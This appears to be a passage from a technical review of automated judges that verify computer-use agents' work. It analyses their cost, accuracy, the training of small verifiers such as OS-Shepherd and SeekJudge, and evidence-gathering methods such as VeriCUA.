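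If each verdict took 10,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens with every model, the 51,200 verdicts would cost about $5,900 with GPT-6 Astra, $2,400 with Opus 5.5, $59 with GPT-6 Luna and $24 with a hosted 9-billion-parameter model at Wan and colleagues' rate. The cheapest commercial tier would now cost only about $35 more than the small open model. But *OSReward* predates the GPT-6 models, so it does not show how accurately Luna would judge.

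### Several questions about one piece of work

Some judges check a list of criteria instead of giving one overall verdict. If the judge checks each criterion in a separate call, the developer pays for it to read the same work every time. Rubric batching puts all the criteria into one call.

In *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026) tested this on legal documents for LangChain, which sells software for building and monitoring agents, and the legal AI company Harvey. An agent completed 40 tasks with 2,348 criteria in total, and several models judged its work both with one call per criterion and with all of a task's criteria batched into one call. The study reports that batching made each model about ten times cheaper. Cost fell less than the number of calls, which dropped by a factor of 59, because a batched judge still has to read every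 criterion and write a verdict on each.

Batching also reduced agreement with the reference verdicts. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, the false-pass rate (how often a judge passed a criterion that the reference had failed) rose from 10.7% with separate calls to 15.6% with batching. A stricter prompt, which told the model to check each part of a criterion, lowered these rates to 9.5% and 14.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far too permissive either way, although batching lowered its false-pass rate from 48.4% to 34.7%.

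The reference verdicts came from Claude Opus 4.7, not from lawyers, so these figures measure agreement with a frontier model, not correctness. GPT-5.5 agreed with Opus on 95.7% of criteria. LangChain also estimates that DeepSeek would be 60 to 1,000 times cheaper than frontier verifiers in training, but calls this a quick extrapolation.

Prompt caching can save a similar amount while the judge still answers one question at a time, which avoids the errors that come from tracking a whole list at once. The provider stores the part of the input that the calls share and charges less to read it again. Anthropic charges 125% of the normal input price to store text for five minutes and, on most models, 10% to reuse it. Asking 59 questions about a 10,000-token record in separate calls would normally mean paying for 590,000 tokens of shared input. With caching, that input costs as much as 70,500 tokens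 at the normal price (12,500 + 58 × 1,000), or about an eighth as much. Caching saves little for a judge that makes one call per trajectory, because different trajectories share only the instructions at the start of the prompt.

### The judge's share of the total bill

A cheaper verifier can save no more than the verifier's share of the total cost. That share was small in *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025), in which Microsoft researchers produced training data for a 7-billion-parameter web agent. A team of larger models attempted web tasks, and three prompted judges filtered the results. One judge read only text, another scored the work against a rubric and the third checked the screenshots. The researchers counted the tokens used in 600 trajectories, averaging about 19 steps each, and calculated what the trajectories would cost with three different models.

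| Cost per trajectory | o4-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting the task | $0.57 | $1.03 | $0.94 |
| All three verifiers | $0.02 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Total, as published | $0.59 | $1.08 | $1.00 |
| Verifiers' share | 3% | 5% | 5% |

Verdicts made up only 5% of this bill. Wrong verdicts cost more than the judging did. The verifiers rejected 18.4% of the trajectories that people considered successful. If a successful attempt costs 94 cents, those rejections waste about 17 cents per success, more than three times the cost of judging it. The verifiers also accepted 16.7% of failures, which then entered the training data. When attempts are this expensive, a developer should pay more for a verdict if that reduces the errors.

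When the agent is small, however, a frontier judge can cost more than the agent. Fara-7B costs about 2.5 cents per task on the WebVoyager benchmark and 6.9 cents on WebTailBench, which has longer tasks. If each attempt also needed a verdict at the average price in *OSReward*, GPT-5.5 would account for 64% of the combined cost on WebVoyager and 39% on WebTailBench. Opus 4.8 would account for 77% and 55%, and OS-Shepherd-9B for 5% and 2%. These shares are approximate because the attempts and verdicts come from different sets of trajectories.

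Developers often use reinforcement learning to train agents of about this size, but they also have to pay for updating the model and running the computers it acts on. Wan and colleagues trained agents of 7 and 8 billion parameters in runs of 75 updates, with 8 tasks per update and 8 attempts at each task. Each run needed 4,800 verdicts and took about a day on eight A100 GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would cost about $380. Judging every attempt would add about $210 with GPT-5.5, $410 with Opus 4.8 or $6 with OS-Shepherd-9B. A laboratory could afford a frontier judge for one run, but the cost would matter over the dozens of runs a research project may need.

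### When building a small verifier pays off

Building a small verifier has its own cost, much of it for the example verdicts that the model learns from. If C is the cost of building it, p the price of a frontier verdict and q the price of a small one, the developer breaks even after

N = C ÷ (p − q) verdicts.

Sun and colleagues collected 321,631 verdicts from strong judges to make the training data for OS-Shepherd. If each verdict had cost 4.4 cents, close to the price of one from GPT-5.5, the labels would have cost about $14,000. Each later verdict from the small model would save about 4.3 cents, so the developer would recover the money after roughly 330,000 verdicts, or six and a half runs of the size described above.

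This calculation does not estimate what Sun and colleagues spent, because they used several judges at different prices and it leaves out staff, the collection of trajectories and the 32 H200 GPUs they trained on. GPU time need not be a large part of the total, though. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned their 9-billion-parameter judge in about 41 hours on eight RTX A6000 GPUs, which would cost about $330 at an assumed $1 per GPU-hour.

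The break-even point depends heavily on the price of the judge that the small model replaces. If frontier prices halved after the developer had bought the labels, it would rise to about 680,000 verdicts. If the small model replaced GPT-5-mini, which costs only 0.08 cents more per verdict than OS-Shepherd-9B, the break-even point would be about 18 million verdicts, or nearly 350 training runs. When a cheap commercial model is accurate enough, few developers could justify building a small verifier just to save money.

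Sun and colleagues released OS-Shepherd's weights, so most users don't face this calculation. Anyone who downloads the model avoids the cost of building it and saves money from the first verdict, if it works well on their own tasks.

### Running the judge on one's own GPUs

The $68 figure for OS-Shepherd-9B is what a hosting company might charge. A laboratory that runs the model itself pays for GPU time instead, so its cost depends on how busy the GPU is. At $2 per GPU-hour, $68 pays for 34 hours on one GPU, and the model would have to return a verdict every 2.4 seconds throughout that time to match the hosted price.

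Training seldom produces such a steady flow. In the 51,200-verdict example, each update needs 256 verdicts (16 tasks × 16 attempts), and many of the requests may arrive close together as the attempts finish. The judge is then mostly idle until the next attempts finish. A GPU reserved for one of Wan and colleagues' day-long runs would cost $48 but judge only 4,800 trajectories, which a hosting company could judge for about $6. The $48 is still much less than the $210 for GPT-5.5, but a laboratory that needs few verdicts would spend less by paying per token.

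Wan and colleagues compare judges by token cost for a related reason. GPU time depends partly on how well the software handles parallel requests, so comparing by GPU time would penalise a judge for a slow implementation. Their published costs therefore exclude idle hardware. However, a self-hosted judge can reuse text it has already processed at almost no cost, and they confirmed from server logs that theirs did so when several requests concerned the same trajectory. Follow-up questions therefore cost little, as long as the answers are short.

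### Waiting for the verdict

Slow verdicts also cost money, because a laboratory pays for its training GPUs even when they are idle. The GPUs already sit idle during each attempt while the computer carries out the agent's chosen action and returns a new screenshot. If the judge starts only when the attempt ends, its working time adds to this idle time. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so one late verdict can delay the whole group.

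Wan and colleagues reduced the delay by letting the judge start while the agent was still working. Their judge, SeekJudge, first writes a short note on each step, recording what the agent clicked and how the screen changed. It then uses the notes to choose which screenshots to examine before giving its verdict. A note doesn't depend on later steps, so the judge can write it while the computer carries out the agent's next actions. Only the final examination has to wait for the end of the attempt. The training program sends each screenshot and action to a separate server, which puts them in order and schedules the work, so developers don't have to change their training code.

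The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with and without this overlap on three sets of desktop tasks. The table shows the average time per round of interaction. Overhead is the time not spent running the agent or the computer, and most of it is spent waiting for the judge.

| Tasks | Overhead, judging afterwards | Overhead, overlapped | Total, judging afterwards | Total, overlapped |
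|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 24.1 s | 8.1 s | 61.0 s | 46.6 s |
| Impress (presentations) | 20.6 s | 9.4 s | 55.3 s | 48.0 s |
| Operating system | 10.2 s | 6.2 s | 59.2 s | 51.8 s |
| Average | 18.3 s | 7.9 s | 58.5 s | 48.8 s |

Overlapping cut the average overhead by 57%, but total time fell by only 17% because the agent and the computer still needed about 40 seconds per round. If these rounds filled a 24-hour training run, overlapping would shorten it by about four hours. The comparison used one pair of runs for each set of tasks, so some of the difference may be chance. In the operating-system tasks, total time fell by 7.4 seconds, although the overhead fell by only 4.0 seconds.

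A single-call judge benefits less from this method because it needs the final screenshots before it can return a verdict. There is also less delay to reduce, because the trainer waits for one call instead of a series.

With a commercial model, a developer can pay more for speed or accept a delay for a discount. Anthropic charges twice the normal price for a faster version of Opus 5.5 and half the normal price for requests it can process later in bulk, so the same verdict costs four times as much in the fast mode as in bulk. The bulk discount suits a developer who is filtering stored trajectories for fine-tuning. It is much less useful in reinforcement learning, where the next update must wait for the verdicts and the cost of idle GPUs could cancel out the savings.

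## Training a small model to judge agents

An untrained small judge is cheap but too lenient to supply rewards. Qwen3.5-9B accepts 40% of the failed runs in *OSReward*, while OS-Shepherd-9B, the same model trained on stronger judges' verdicts, accepts 14%. Much of this improvement comes from the model becoming stricter. It also became better at telling good runs from bad ones, but by less, and it remains well behind the best frontier judges on hard runs.

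### Earlier attempts

Researchers first trained a small model to do only part of the judging. In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced WebJudge, which makes one call to list the task's requirements, one per screenshot to score its relevance, and one to give the verdict. A run with 100 screenshots therefore needs 102 calls to a commercial model. To reduce the number of calls, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do the scoring, using examples from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.7 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The resulting model, WebJudge-7B, describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, so the commercial model is called only twice, however long the run is.

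With o4-mini in those two roles, the verdicts matched human labels on 87.0% of runs from six web agents, compared with 85.7% when o4-mini did everything. The small model's training data came from only three of the agents, but the gain carried over to the other three, where agreement was 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than with o4-mini alone.

The results were less favourable on *AgentRewardBench*, where GPT-4o gave the verdict. When the small model replaced GPT-4o in scoring the screenshots, precision rose from 73.7% to 75.7% but success recall fell from 71.2% to 58.0%. One possible reason is that GPT-4o receives only the screenshots that the small model selects, so it may reject a successful run if the screenshot that proves success is left out.

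In *CODA*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give the verdict itself. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is too large to count as a small verifier here. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge runs from OSWorld and WebArena, then trained on the about 4,700 judgments that matched verified outcomes. They tested the judge on *AgentRewardBench* and on 377 runs from ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software.

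| Judge | Precision, AgentRewardBench | Success recall, AgentRewardBench | Precision, ScienceBoard | Success recall, ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 72B model | 64.5% | 83.4% | 41.5% | 80.1% |
| Fine-tuned 72B model | 73.5% | 79.0% | 43.7% | 80.1% |
| Four votes, all must accept | 76.1% | 79.5% | 58.6% | 75.3% |
| Four votes with mixed image sizes | 78.9% | 77.4% | 65.7% | 77.9% |
| Four votes, tuned and untuned models | 81.2% | 76.8% | 69.5% | 74.2% |

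The paper credits fine-tuning mainly with better recall, but in its figures precision improved and recall did not. On ScienceBoard, fine-tuning added only 2.2 points of precision, because a few thousand judgments of web and office tasks had taught the model little about judging work in specialised scientific programs. Accepting a run only when four sampled verdicts agreed added another 15 points but required four times as many calls.

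*CODA*'s filter also needs a known outcome for every run, which limits it to tasks that have a checking program or a human label. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) found that GPT-4o fell well short of human experts, so paid annotators marked steps as right or wrong and GPT-4o wrote only the explanations. Such labels are trustworthy but too expensive to collect for tens of thousands of long runs.

### The OS-Shepherd recipe

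Sun and colleagues wanted about 100 times as many labelled runs as their benchmark contained, so they used strong judges to label them and added no new human labels. (Their project is separate from GUI-Shepherd and Web-Shepherd, which scores the steps of web agents.) Judges share a tendency to accept failed runs that look finished, and a small model trained on one judge's verdicts would learn that judge's mistakes along with its skill. Most of the recipe's five steps are meant to limit this problem.

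The first step was to collect varied runs. Agents from five model families (Claude, Gemini, GPT, Kimi and Qwen) attempted tasks on the web, Windows and Ubuntu. Public collections supplied more runs, including all of those on macOS and Android. Judges rely heavily on the agent's own account of its work, and different models write these accounts differently. A small judge trained on only one family's runs might learn to recognize how that family reports success rather than whether the agent completed the task.

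The team also gathered extra failures, because examples of what to reject help a lenient model most. The Android collection gave the same tasks to a strong agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a much weaker one, Qwen2.5-VL. This mismatch produced about 1,000 of the false successes the team used in the last step.

Next, several strong judges labelled each run, producing 321,631 verdicts in total, or roughly four per run. The team varied both the judging model and the screenshots it received, since either can change a verdict. They used only strong judges because diversity helps only when the judges are similarly accurate, and weak ones would mostly have added lenient votes.

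The third step was to discard disputed runs. The team kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of the runs passed, leaving some 70,000. The team did not settle the rest by majority vote because voting does little to correct mistakes that judges share. A training set can leave out difficult runs, although a benchmark has to include them to be a fair test.

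The team then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to write a short justification followed by a verdict. Most of the training justifications came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, because freely mixing the writing styles of different judges had made early training unstable. If Gemini had not judged a run, or its verdict did not match the label, the team used the justification of another judge whose verdict did. Each run supplied up to two examples, one asking only for a verdict and one also asking for ratings of efficiency and side effects. The resulting 96,600 examples showed different selections of screenshots, so that the finished judge would be robust to changes in its input. The team trained for three passes over the data but kept the model from the end of the first, because the later passes brought no improvement.

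Fine-tuning corrected most of the leniency, but the model still had trouble with false successes. Finally, the team trained it with reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, most of them false successes. They chose runs where the model's most likely answer was wrong but some of its randomly sampled answers were right.

The reason for this choice is the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which learns by comparing several answers to the same question. For each run, the model wrote eight answers. A correct verdict in the required format earned 1, a wrong verdict in that format 0.1, and any other output 0. GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If two of the eight verdicts are correct, for example, the average reward is 0.325, so the correct answers are 0.675 above it and the wrong ones 0.225 below. If all eight verdicts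 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that run. After about 150 updates, accuracy on a held-out part of this set had risen from about 70% to 77%.

### What the training changed

The team applied the same recipe to a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The table compares both models before and after training, on the full *OSReward* set and on its 284 hard runs.

| Model | Failure recall | Success recall | Accuracy | Failure recall, hard | Success recall, hard | Balanced accuracy, hard |
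|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.9% | 98.9% | 76.7% | 14.1% | 97.7% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.0% | 86.6% | 86.1% | 57.6% | 66.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 74.5% | 92.4% | 82.2% | 36.9% | 83.7% | 60.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.6% | 60.1% | 68.6% | 64.3% |

On the full set, training led the 9-billion-parameter model to reject about 150 more of the 579 failures, but also about 55 more of the 440 successes. The share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 65% to 82%. If the recalls stayed the same but the agent succeeded only one time in five, that share would rise from 38% to 61%, about the same as for Claude Haiku 4.5.

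On the hard runs, the model rejected 86 more failures and 27 more successes. Its plain accuracy rose from 39.4% to 60.2%, but its balanced accuracy rose by only six points, so most of the gain in plain accuracy came from rejecting more runs in a set where 70% are failures. The six-point gain is itself uncertain, because the set has only 86 successes and 198 failures, which gives balanced accuracy a margin of error of about six points either way.

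Reinforcement learning left the model's overall ability to tell successes from failures about the same, but made it accept fewer failures and reject more successes. Sun and colleagues describe this stage in similar terms. If a judge returns a probability, a developer could get a similar effect by raising the score required for acceptance. OS-Shepherd writes its verdict in words, so the team had to train it to be stricter.

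Whether lost successes matter depends on how a developer uses the verdicts. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats a false fail as the less serious mistake, since it leads only to a retry or a discarded sample. That holds when training data is plentiful, but less so when successes are scarce or a retry may undo finished work. The type of success lost also matters. OS-Shepherd-9B rejects a third of the hard successes, many of which reached the goal by a roundabout route. An agent trained on its verdicts might therefore learn to avoid valid but unusual solutions.

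The 35-billion-parameter model improves little on the smaller one. Its accuracy on the full set is half a point lower, and its 2.4-point lead in balanced accuracy on the hard set could be chance. Its clearest advantage is in grading how well a successful run was done. Averaged over efficiency and side effects, it scored 56.8%, compared with 49.0% for the smaller model and 63.5% for GPT-5.5. Giving every run the same rating would score 50%.

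The team concludes that size contributes little once a model has this training, but their comparison tests this only in a limited way. The larger model has about four times as many parameters, but it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, fewer than the 9-billion-parameter model does. A larger model that used all of its parameters might gain more from the same data.

### Whether it matches commercial judges

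The paper's claim that OS-Shepherd matches commercial judges holds on the full set only for the cheap ones. OS-Shepherd-9B has the same accuracy as GPT-5-mini (86.1%), slightly higher than GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and slightly lower than Gemini 3 Flash (87.0%). Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lead it by about three and a half points.

On the hard runs, the ranking of the judges depends on the measure. The paper states that the small model, OS-Shepherd-9B, leads every judge of similar price. This holds for plain accuracy, where it scores 60.2%, against 57.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 56.3% for GPT-5-mini. By balanced accuracy, it comes last of the three with 61.9%, behind Gemini 3 Flash at 65.2% and GPT-5-mini at 62.8%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the evidence doesn't show that any of the three is better at telling good hard runs from bad ones. OS-Shepherd-9B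 is stricter, however, rejecting more than half of the hard failures while the other two reject less than half.

On the hard runs, Opus 4.8 leads OS-Shepherd-9B by 7.8 points of balanced accuracy, and GPT-5.5 leads it by 5.1. The paper claims that training closed most of the gap to the frontier. On the hard set, this is true for plain accuracy, where training closed 69% of the gap between the untuned model and Opus 4.8, but not for balanced accuracy, where it closed 43%.

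OS-Shepherd also had an advantage on this benchmark. The team trained it with the benchmark's own judging prompt, on runs that came partly from the same collection system, while the commercial judges had only the prompt to go on for the labelling rules. The team screened the training instructions for near-copies of the benchmark's tasks and found none, so the model had not been trained on the test tasks. It might still compare less well under another developer's labelling rules.

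### Results on other benchmarks

Sun and colleagues therefore tested the judges on runs from OSWorld, WebArena and AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, using each benchmark's checking programs as the reference. The two OS-Shepherd models were the best open judges on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, and were level with the frontier group on WebArena. On all three benchmarks they beat every general open model, including Qwen3.5-397B, which has about 44 times as many parameters as the smaller OS-Shepherd model.

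The advantage again came from rejecting failed runs. Most of the OSWorld and AndroidWorld runs succeeded, and the typical general Qwen judge accepted nearly all runs, while OS-Shepherd-9B caught far more of the failures. Most runs in the WebArena sample failed, and the untuned Qwen3.5-9B accepted so many of these failures that it was less accurate than a judge that always answered "fail". General Qwen judges of every size from 30 to 397 billion parameters showed the same leniency, which suggests that strictness has to come from training rather than model size.

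These results are encouraging, but the training data covered some of the benchmarks' software, though none of their tasks or runs. The Android runs used AndroidWorld's system, a small part of the web data came from WebArena's self-hosted sites, and the team built its Ubuntu machine on OSWorld's. The test therefore shows that the training carries over to new tasks in partly familiar software. The *CODA* judge's small gain on ScienceBoard is a reason to be careful about claiming more.

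A strict judge may also get an inflated score, because the checking programs reject some good work. When a program wrongly rejects a run, a judge that also rejects it is marked correct. Sun and colleagues report that balanced accuracy stayed roughly flat on these benchmarks, so training mainly made the judge stricter there and did little to help it tell good runs from bad ones.

All of these tests come from the team that built the model. ZJUSCL's *CUAStepBench Leaderboard* has since made an outside check possible with its 278 human-labelled tasks. The same research group trained SeekJudge-9B, a later judge of the same size.

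### What the student inherits

Keeping only runs on which the judges agree removes the mistakes that one judge makes and the others avoid, but not the mistakes that they all make. If four judges each erred on 10% of runs, independently of one another, all four would be wrong together on only one run in 10,000. In *OSReward*, all the judges in the pool were wrong together on about 1% of runs. At that rate, about 700 of the 70,000 training runs would have a wrong label on which all the judges agreed. The real number could be higher, since each training run had only about four judges, and a few judges are more likely to all be wrong than many. Many of the wrong labels would probably be failed runs marked as successes, the judges' most common error.

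Reinforcement learning cannot correct these labels, because its reward depends on them. If the strong judges had all accepted a failed run, the small model would receive a reward of 1 for accepting it and 0.1 for rejecting it. The false successes in this stage are therefore those the strong judges had already recognised. Training on them can bring the small model closer to the strong judges, but does not directly train it to catch failed runs that the strong judges accept.

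Adding teachers from more companies may not solve the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Each score was the probability that a judge would rank a true success above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the complete task specification, which was more than the agent had received, changed its score from 0.640 to 0.632. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3-70B all rated failure much less likely when the agent's wording asserted success, regardless of the actual outcome.

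The tasks were conversational, and the judges were older than the best ones in *OSReward*, so the effect may be weaker for OS-Shepherd's teachers. Still, the result shows that the same wording can mislead models from three different developers, and when it does, their agreement is poor evidence that a label is right.

OS-Shepherd-9B's scores are consistent with it having inherited the limits of the judges it learned from. On the hard runs, its balanced accuracy is 61.9%, almost the same as the 61.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reasoning it was mostly trained to imitate. This could be a coincidence, since the labels came from several judges and some of them were probably better on hard runs. But a similar score would also be expected if the small model had learned to reason much as Gemini does and had seldom seen a correct explanation of a run that Gemini misjudged. The small model also rates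 quality no better than a judge that gives every run the same rating, even though more than 60% of its training examples required a quality rating. Training on other judges' ratings could not help much, because even the best judge in the study was weak at this.

Some of the remaining errors involve reading the screen. According to the model card for OS-Copilot's *OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B*, the judge may miss fine-grained visual failures, especially on hard cases. The reinforcement learning stage updated only the language part of each model, not the part that processes images. It could teach the judge to doubt a confident claim, but it could not improve the image processing the judge needs to spot a misread number or a wrong selection.

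### The missing disputed cases

The filter discarded about 12,000 runs on which the judges disagreed, and these were probably among the most instructive. *OSReward*'s hard set consists mostly of runs on which human annotators disagreed. Judges and people don't always disagree about the same runs, but both have trouble when a record is misleading or a successful run looks untidy. The student was therefore trained mainly on clear cases before being tested on the unclear ones in the hard set. The last training stage returned to some difficult runs, but only ones on which the judges had agreed.

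The training runs also differ from the benchmark in length. Half had 12 steps or fewer and 90% had 25 or fewer, while the benchmark includes runs of up to 100 steps. The training data therefore gives a small judge few examples of long runs, which are the hardest to check from the final screenshots.

The filter also removed any examples of justified doubt from the training data. Every label is a firm success or failure, even when the evidence in the record is inconclusive. A student model trained on these labels has little opportunity to learn when to be unsure, which matters if a developer wants the judge to flag doubtful runs for a stronger model.

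It made sense to leave out the disputed runs because a majority vote would have mislabeled many of them. Training on failed runs labeled as successes would have taught the judge the leniency that the team wanted to remove. The published results compare the untuned, fine-tuned and final models, so they don't show whether a less selective filter would have produced a better or worse judge.

As an alternative for future work, Sun and colleagues suggest training on how strongly the judges agree. If three of four judges reject a run, the label could be a 25% chance of success instead of a firm failure. The student would then train on the disputed runs and learn to treat them as uncertain. Runs that all the judges get wrong would still have confident, incorrect labels.

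Using verified outcomes, as in *CODA*, removes wrong labels but doesn't necessarily restore the hardest runs to the training data. Sun, Cao and colleagues kept a teacher's judgment only when it matched the known result. If every teacher misjudged a run, there was no correct reasoning to copy, so the run dropped out. The student therefore learned only from runs that at least one teacher had judged correctly.

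People could label some of the disputed runs instead. At the pace of the *OSReward* annotators, labelling all 12,000 would take roughly 9,500 hours. Labelling a thousand would take about 800 hours, which is realistic for a laboratory that plans to use the judge in many training runs. Those labels would be most useful in the reinforcement learning stage, because it used only about 3,100 runs and a wrong label there directly rewards the judge for a wrong verdict.

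A smaller set of known outcomes can also improve a judge without training its weights. The method in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* keeps the model fixed and repeatedly revises its written judging instructions, using a small number of runs with known outcomes to test which revisions help. Because those outcomes come from the environment, the corrections don't depend on another model having judged the runs correctly.

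## Giving a cheap model more evidence before it decides

Training can make a small judge stricter, but it can't provide evidence missing from the judge's input. Most of the judges described so far get a fixed selection of screenshots and answer once. A verifier can instead search the recording, or the computer itself, for the evidence it needs. Searching helps cheap models, though much of the published gain comes from extra strictness. It can also use so many tokens that a cheap model costs as much per verdict as Claude Opus 4.8.

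### Finding the decisive screenshot

*VeriCUA*, by Sun and colleagues, examines a phone recording in which the agent answered with a plausible park, although a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one. Two of the three ordinary judges in their comparison accepted the run. A judge that receives only the last five screenshots cannot catch this mistake because it never sees the map.

Sending every screenshot can confuse a small model. Wan and colleagues tested this on 123 trajectories that could each be judged from a single screenshot. They always gave an 8-billion-parameter judge that screenshot and added increasing numbers of other screenshots from the same run. The judge's precision fell from 56% to 45% while its success recall rose slightly, so the extra screenshots made it more lenient. Adding meaningless images with the same number of tokens did no such harm, so the problem was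 the competing content rather than the length of the input.

Stronger models may handle extra screenshots better. When Sun and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash more of the final screenshots in a single call, it became more accurate on *OSReward*'s hard runs, but it was still less accurate than their searching verifier.

Wan and colleagues designed SeekJudge to separate finding the right screenshot from reading it. One 9-billion-parameter model performs every task, in separate calls. The model's notes on each step of the run form a text timeline.

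The model then reads the timeline and decides whether it has enough evidence for a verdict. If not, it picks one screenshot and writes a focused question about it. A fresh call receives only that question and image and returns a text answer, which is added to the timeline. The model can repeat this up to eight times. No call contains more than two images, so on a run with 52 images the largest request is about 12,000 tokens, less than a sixth of CUAJudge's.

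At the end, the model rates the run from 0 to 100 on seven scales, including how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence is for success and for failure. A small statistical model combines the ratings into one score, and the judge accepts the run if the score passes a threshold.

Wan and colleagues trained the model by distillation. DeepSeek-V3.2 processed the timelines and generated the questions, while Gemini 3 Flash processed the images. The team recorded every call on nearly 11,000 tasks and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on about 45,000 examples, so it learned the teacher models' search steps as well as their conclusions.

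### How much SeekJudge gains

To test it, the same team built CUAStepBench, a set of 278 human-labelled trajectories from 177 applications. They report F1, which combines precision and success recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × success recall ÷ (precision + success recall).

F1 doesn't count correctly rejected failures, so a lenient judge can score well on it. The human expert's published scores imply that 145 of the runs succeeded and 133 failed. The failure recall and balanced accuracy in the table are calculated using those counts.

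| Judge | Precision | Success recall | Failure recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 80.3% | 84.1% | 77% | 82.2 | 81% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 70.3% | 89% | 77.9 | 80% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 68.6% | 80.8% | 60% | 74.2 | 70% |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 78.6% | 60.7% | 82% | 68.5 | 71% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 74.2% | 63.4% | 76% | 68.4 | 70% |
| Accepting every run | 52.2% | 100% | 0% | 68.6 | 50% |

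SeekJudge-9B scores about six points higher in F1 than either OS-Shepherd-9B or CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini. But accepting every run would match the F1 of those two judges, so the lead alone is weak evidence that SeekJudge-9B is more accurate. The three are level in balanced accuracy. SeekJudge-9B accepts about 40% of the failed runs and OS-Shepherd-9B about 24%, so OS-Shepherd-9B is the safer source of training data at these settings.

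A practical advantage of SeekJudge is that a developer can raise its threshold. When Wan and colleagues plotted its results at every threshold, OS-Shepherd-9B fell below the curve, so SeekJudge would recognise more of the successes at the same false positive rate. CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini was close to the curve. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was above it, but cost about a hundred times as much as SeekJudge in a separate test on 43 runs.

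How the team chose the trajectories makes the comparison harder to interpret. They ran SeekJudge with its teacher models on a larger pool and kept the trajectories for which it had little confidence in either success or failure. This removed easy trajectories, but it also removed any that SeekJudge's teachers had confidently misjudged. The team did not apply a similar filter for the other judges' confident mistakes.

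The statistical model that produces the final score was also fitted on data from the test benchmarks. When the team fitted it on other data, F1 on CUAStepBench ranged from 70.1 to 75.8, so the choice of fitting data can remove most of the lead.

*AgentRewardBench* gives a cleaner comparison because none of these judges chose its trajectories. On this benchmark, SeekJudge-9B has 74.2% precision and 79.2% success recall, while CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini has 75.2% and 53.6%. With a threshold that matches CUAJudge's false positive rate, SeekJudge would find 70% of the successes instead of 54%. Fitting SeekJudge's score on other benchmarks barely changes its F1 on *AgentRewardBench*.

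Most of the benefit seems to come from the timeline. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in place of the small model, SeekJudge scored 72.6 on CUAStepBench from the timeline alone and 74.9 when it could also ask questions, a small gain for 278 runs. Questions helped more in finding individual wrong steps, where F1 rose from 38.7 to 45.7. The small model still finds only a third of the wrong steps.

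### Looking beyond the recording

Searching a recording cannot help if the decisive fact never appeared on screen, as with the unsaved spreadsheet. VeriCUA can check the file directly if the machine is still available.

It first looks at what the machine contains, such as the installed applications, their folders and their databases. It then turns the instruction into a list of requirements and marks the essential ones. For each essential requirement, it writes short read-only checks, such as reading a file, querying a database or looking at a setting. It uses the results to decide what to check next.

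VeriCUA uses fixed rules to turn the findings into a verdict. It can use the agent's own report to decide where to look, but not as proof that the agent met a requirement. One reading of a saved file or database is enough proof. To mark a requirement as unmet, VeriCUA needs two separate checks that contradict it. The run passes if the agent met every essential requirement and fails if any of them is marked unmet. Otherwise, VeriCUA abstains.

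In one test, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. A judge that saw the final screen accepted the run, and so did a checking program that a model wrote. VeriCUA read the phone's media storage and rejected the run.

The next table compares VeriCUA with a judge that saw only the final screenshot. Both used Gemini 3 Flash, and each benchmark's own checking programs supplied the correct answers. An abstention counts as a rejection.

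| Environment | False positives, final screenshot | False positives, VeriCUA | Success recall, final screenshot | Success recall, VeriCUA | VeriCUA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 69.7% | 87.9% | 18% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 75.0% | 71.3% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 5.4% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 30% |

VeriCUA cut false positives by half or more without missing many successful runs. On ScienceBoard, where few runs succeed, its precision was 77.4%, compared with 42.9% for the judge that saw one screenshot. Its true error rate on OSWorld may be lower than measured, since Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of its 28 false positives there to mistakes in the checking programs. But a judge with one screenshot is a weak baseline, and they did not test a frontier model with several screenshots in this setting.

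Access to files mattered most for reaching a decision. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA could decide 45% of runs from the screen alone and 82% when it could also read files and databases. It accepted three of the 41 failures in both cases.

### What searching adds on recorded runs

When the machine is no longer available, VeriCUA works only from the recording. It searches the recording up to three times, first for evidence that each requirement was met and then for evidence against it. If that doesn't settle the case, it uses the verdict it made with an ordinary single call before searching. The table compares VeriCUA with single calls on *OSReward*.

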